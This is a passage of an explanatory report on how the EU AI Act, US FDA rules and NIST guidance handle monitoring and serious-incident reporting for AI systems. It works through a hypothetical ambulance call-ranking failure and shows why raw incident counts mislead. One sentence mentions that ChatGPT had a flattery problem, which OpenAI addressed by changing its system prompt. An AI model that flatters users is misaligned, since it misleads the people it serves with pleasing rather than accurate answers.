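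Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override it and switch it off.

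Article 4, a more general rule on staff knowledge, applies to all AI systems. It used to require companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires them only to take measures to support that knowledge. Companies need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

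Developers of general-purpose models, such as those inside ChatGPT, have different duties. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The article sets no fixed deadline. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

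A death after a long conversation with a chatbot could therefore lead to a report about the model, even though the chatbot is not a high-risk system. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the developer about serious incidents, but Article 55 places no such duty on anyone, so the developer has to learn of the death from its own monitoring, the family or the press.

### What applies in December 2026

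The amending regulation left some of the Act's dates alone and moved others.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, and the rule on staff knowledge |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed purposes |
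| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products |

Enforcement of the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models began in August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The EU did not defer the duty to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

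It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. The EU postponed the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets out deployers' duties, but the rules on monitoring and incident reporting are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that providers of some high-risk products, including lifts and medical devices, have had to monitor and report since 2 August 2026.

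Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act (apart from its bans) applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. On this wording, Articles 72 and 73 do not yet bind any provider of a high-risk system. A cautious manufacturer would probably monitor and report anyway.

Under the same exemption, a company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply, by 2 August 2030. But a system can become less safe even if its design doesn't change, for example when a hospital's patients change. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off major improvements, since these would bring the system under the Act.

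### One death, from the call to the regulator

Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls. The provider first sold it in January 2028, so the exemption does not apply. On 1 March a woman calls because her husband is confused and slurring his words. She says he seems drunk, although he hasn't had a drink. These are signs of a stroke, but the software gives the call a low priority. The ambulance takes 90 minutes to arrive, and the man dies that night. On 20 March a nurse who reviews delayed calls listens to the recording and suspects the software was at fault.

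| Latest date | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Ambulance service | Tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities |
| 30 March | Provider | Report the death to the national market surveillance authority |
| 6 April | Authority | Take appropriate measures, within seven days of the report |

Article 26 requires the ambulance service to act "immediately", which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the ambulance service takes over the provider's duties. The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report, and must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority can order the provider to fix the software, or to withdraw or recall it if nothing else would remove a serious risk. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately.

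During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before it alters the software in a way that could obscure the cause. Under the draft guidance, software updates and changes of settings can count as such alterations. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt the same night it recognised the flattery problem. The ambulance software's provider could still act that quickly, because informing an authority takes only minutes, but it would have to preserve the old version and its logs.

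If one company made both the ranking software and the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office takes over as regulator. It can inspect premises, demand access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to step in, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, compared with the seven days allowed after an incident report.

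At most 17 days pass between the nurse's discovery and the authority's first measures. But the man had died 19 days before she reviewed the call. The Act sets no deadline for noticing an incident, and the later deadlines would not have started without her review.

### When the affected person does not know about the AI

The widow knows what she said and how long she waited, but not that software ranked the call. The duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI does not help her, because the software interacts with the call-taker, not her. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when a system on the high-risk list helps to make decisions about them. This is difficult in an emergency, because a recorded announcement would delay the call and few people would read a notice on the ambulance service's website beforehand. She has a right to complain to the authority, and possibly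 a right to an explanation of the decision, but she would have to know about the software to use either.

People who use an AI system at home have even less protection of this kind, because the Act does not treat someone as a deployer if their use is personal and non-professional. With a high-risk health app, for example, no trained person has to be involved, and only the provider has a duty to look for incidents. The rule on staff knowledge does not cover the public either.

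The draft guidance could widen the gap because it excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". If the man's wife had used a health app instead of calling an ambulance, its provider might argue that her remark about drunkenness had caused the wrong advice. But users in the British trial of medical chatbots often left out necessary information, so providers should expect such omissions. Regulators should decide whether an error was unexpected by considering what the provider could have learned from testing its system with ordinary people. Otherwise, a provider that never ran such a test could call almost any mistake unexpected.

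### Medical devices in the United States

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety. This is a problem for AI developers, who may want to retrain a model often. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks and benefits. It can then make those changes without another application.

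For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to adjust its model to each hospital's patients and release the new version only if it reaches a set accuracy on patients left out of the training data. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider specifies at the first assessment.

A change plan covers the company's changes to the device, but not changes in the patients. In September 2025 the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources companies and hospitals use, how they detect a decline, what should trigger a response, and how users affect a device's results. The request created no new duties. Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

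American device makers must already report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, which is longer than the EU allows. But they must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would probably cause death or serious injury. This requirement covers some near misses that Article 73 leaves out.

Outside medicine, the main federal guidance on monitoring is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, recommends that organisations monitor systems in operation and have a way to collect feedback from users. Mukundan and colleagues note that its accompanying playbook also recommends responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. That recommendation would cover many cases of distribution shift.

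### What a count of incidents can show

Data collected to satisfy a regulator can be accurate and still be of little use for judging safety. Lin and colleagues give the example of California's "disengagement" reports, in which companies testing automated vehicles had to state how often the automated driving was interrupted and how far the cars had driven. The companies chose their own cars, routes and test conditions, so the reports don't reliably rank their systems, even though they can look like a ranking. The state never intended the figures for such comparisons.

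Incident reports under Article 73 will be harder still to compare, because the article does not ask for a count of total use. The expected number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses · harm rate · share of harms noticed and reported

The table compares two invented providers.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
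| Harms | 100 | 200 |
| Share noticed and reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 20 |

Provider B's system is twice as dangerous but produces fewer than half as many reports. Publishing the number of uses would not correct this, because both systems are used equally often. If provider B improved its monitoring until it noticed half of all harms, its reports would rise from 20 to 100, though its system would be no more dangerous. An authority that punished companies for high report counts would discourage them from looking for harms.

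Reports of single cases can also miss harm that is visible only across many cases. Suppose that 10,000 people with strokes call for an ambulance, and that 3,000 of them would be permanently disabled with normal call handling. Software that sometimes ranks strokes too low raises that number to 3,300. The software has caused 300 disabilities, but the chance that it caused any one patient's disability is only 300 / 3,300, or about 9%. The draft guidance is inconsistent about whether the harm must be "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have happened without the fault. Under the stricter "more probable" test, none of the 3,300 cases would need a report without further evidence, such as a recording that clearly described a stroke.

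The provider also controls much of the evidence. It decides what to log, and it normally has to report an incident once it judges that a link to its system is likely. The European Commission defines a malfunction partly as a failure to reach the performance stated in the provider's own documents, so a provider that states a lower performance can meet it more easily. This control is a reason for openness about methods, as it is with Waymo's crash studies. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who compares deployed systems should first state what was measured, how much use the data cover, under what conditions, and who collected them.

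The Commission has a good answer to part of this criticism, because one purpose of Article 73 is early warning, which does not require a count of total use. A single report that the software confuses strokes with drunkenness is enough reason for every other ambulance service to check its own calls. Incident reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they cannot show how common it is or which provider is safer. Monitoring under Article 72 could show this if the provider followed a representative sample of users. The article's stated aim is continued compliance with the Act, which overlaps with safety because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A monitoring plan that relies on complaints might formally meet that aim but still miss most of the harm.

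### Cost, feasibility and privacy

Companies told the EU that complying with the Act was too expensive, and the EU partly agreed. It dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the EU's changes as cutting costs without materially altering safety obligations. This flexibility is sensible because a hiring tool and a call-ranking system need different data. But if every provider collects different data, the results will be hard to compare, even between two systems that do the same job.

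The EU gave feasibility as its reason for the new dates, since technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on incident reports, and published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Companies needed the guidance, since *AI Act incident notification* had criticised the Act for being vague about when an incident is serious. The draft gives examples, such as an injury that requires a hospital stay.

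The Commission also worries about receiving too many reports, so under its draft an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. As a result, a provider may not have to report the first few times its software wrongly rejects someone, even though a warning would be most useful then.

Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting harm often requires knowing what happened to people afterwards. To discover the stroke case, someone had to listen to a private call and compare it with a medical outcome. EU data protection law still applies to such work. The amended Act allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when other data is not enough, but they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. An ambulance service might need such data to check whether the software underestimates the urgency of calls from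 a particular minority.

Random samples would reduce the work and the loss of privacy. Suppose the ambulance service picks 300 low-priority calls at random each month and checks what happened to those patients. At ten minutes per call, this takes 50 hours a month. If none of the 300 was a real emergency, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of low-priority calls that the software ranked too low. The bound does not depend on complaints, and the service would have to look at only 300 people's records a month.
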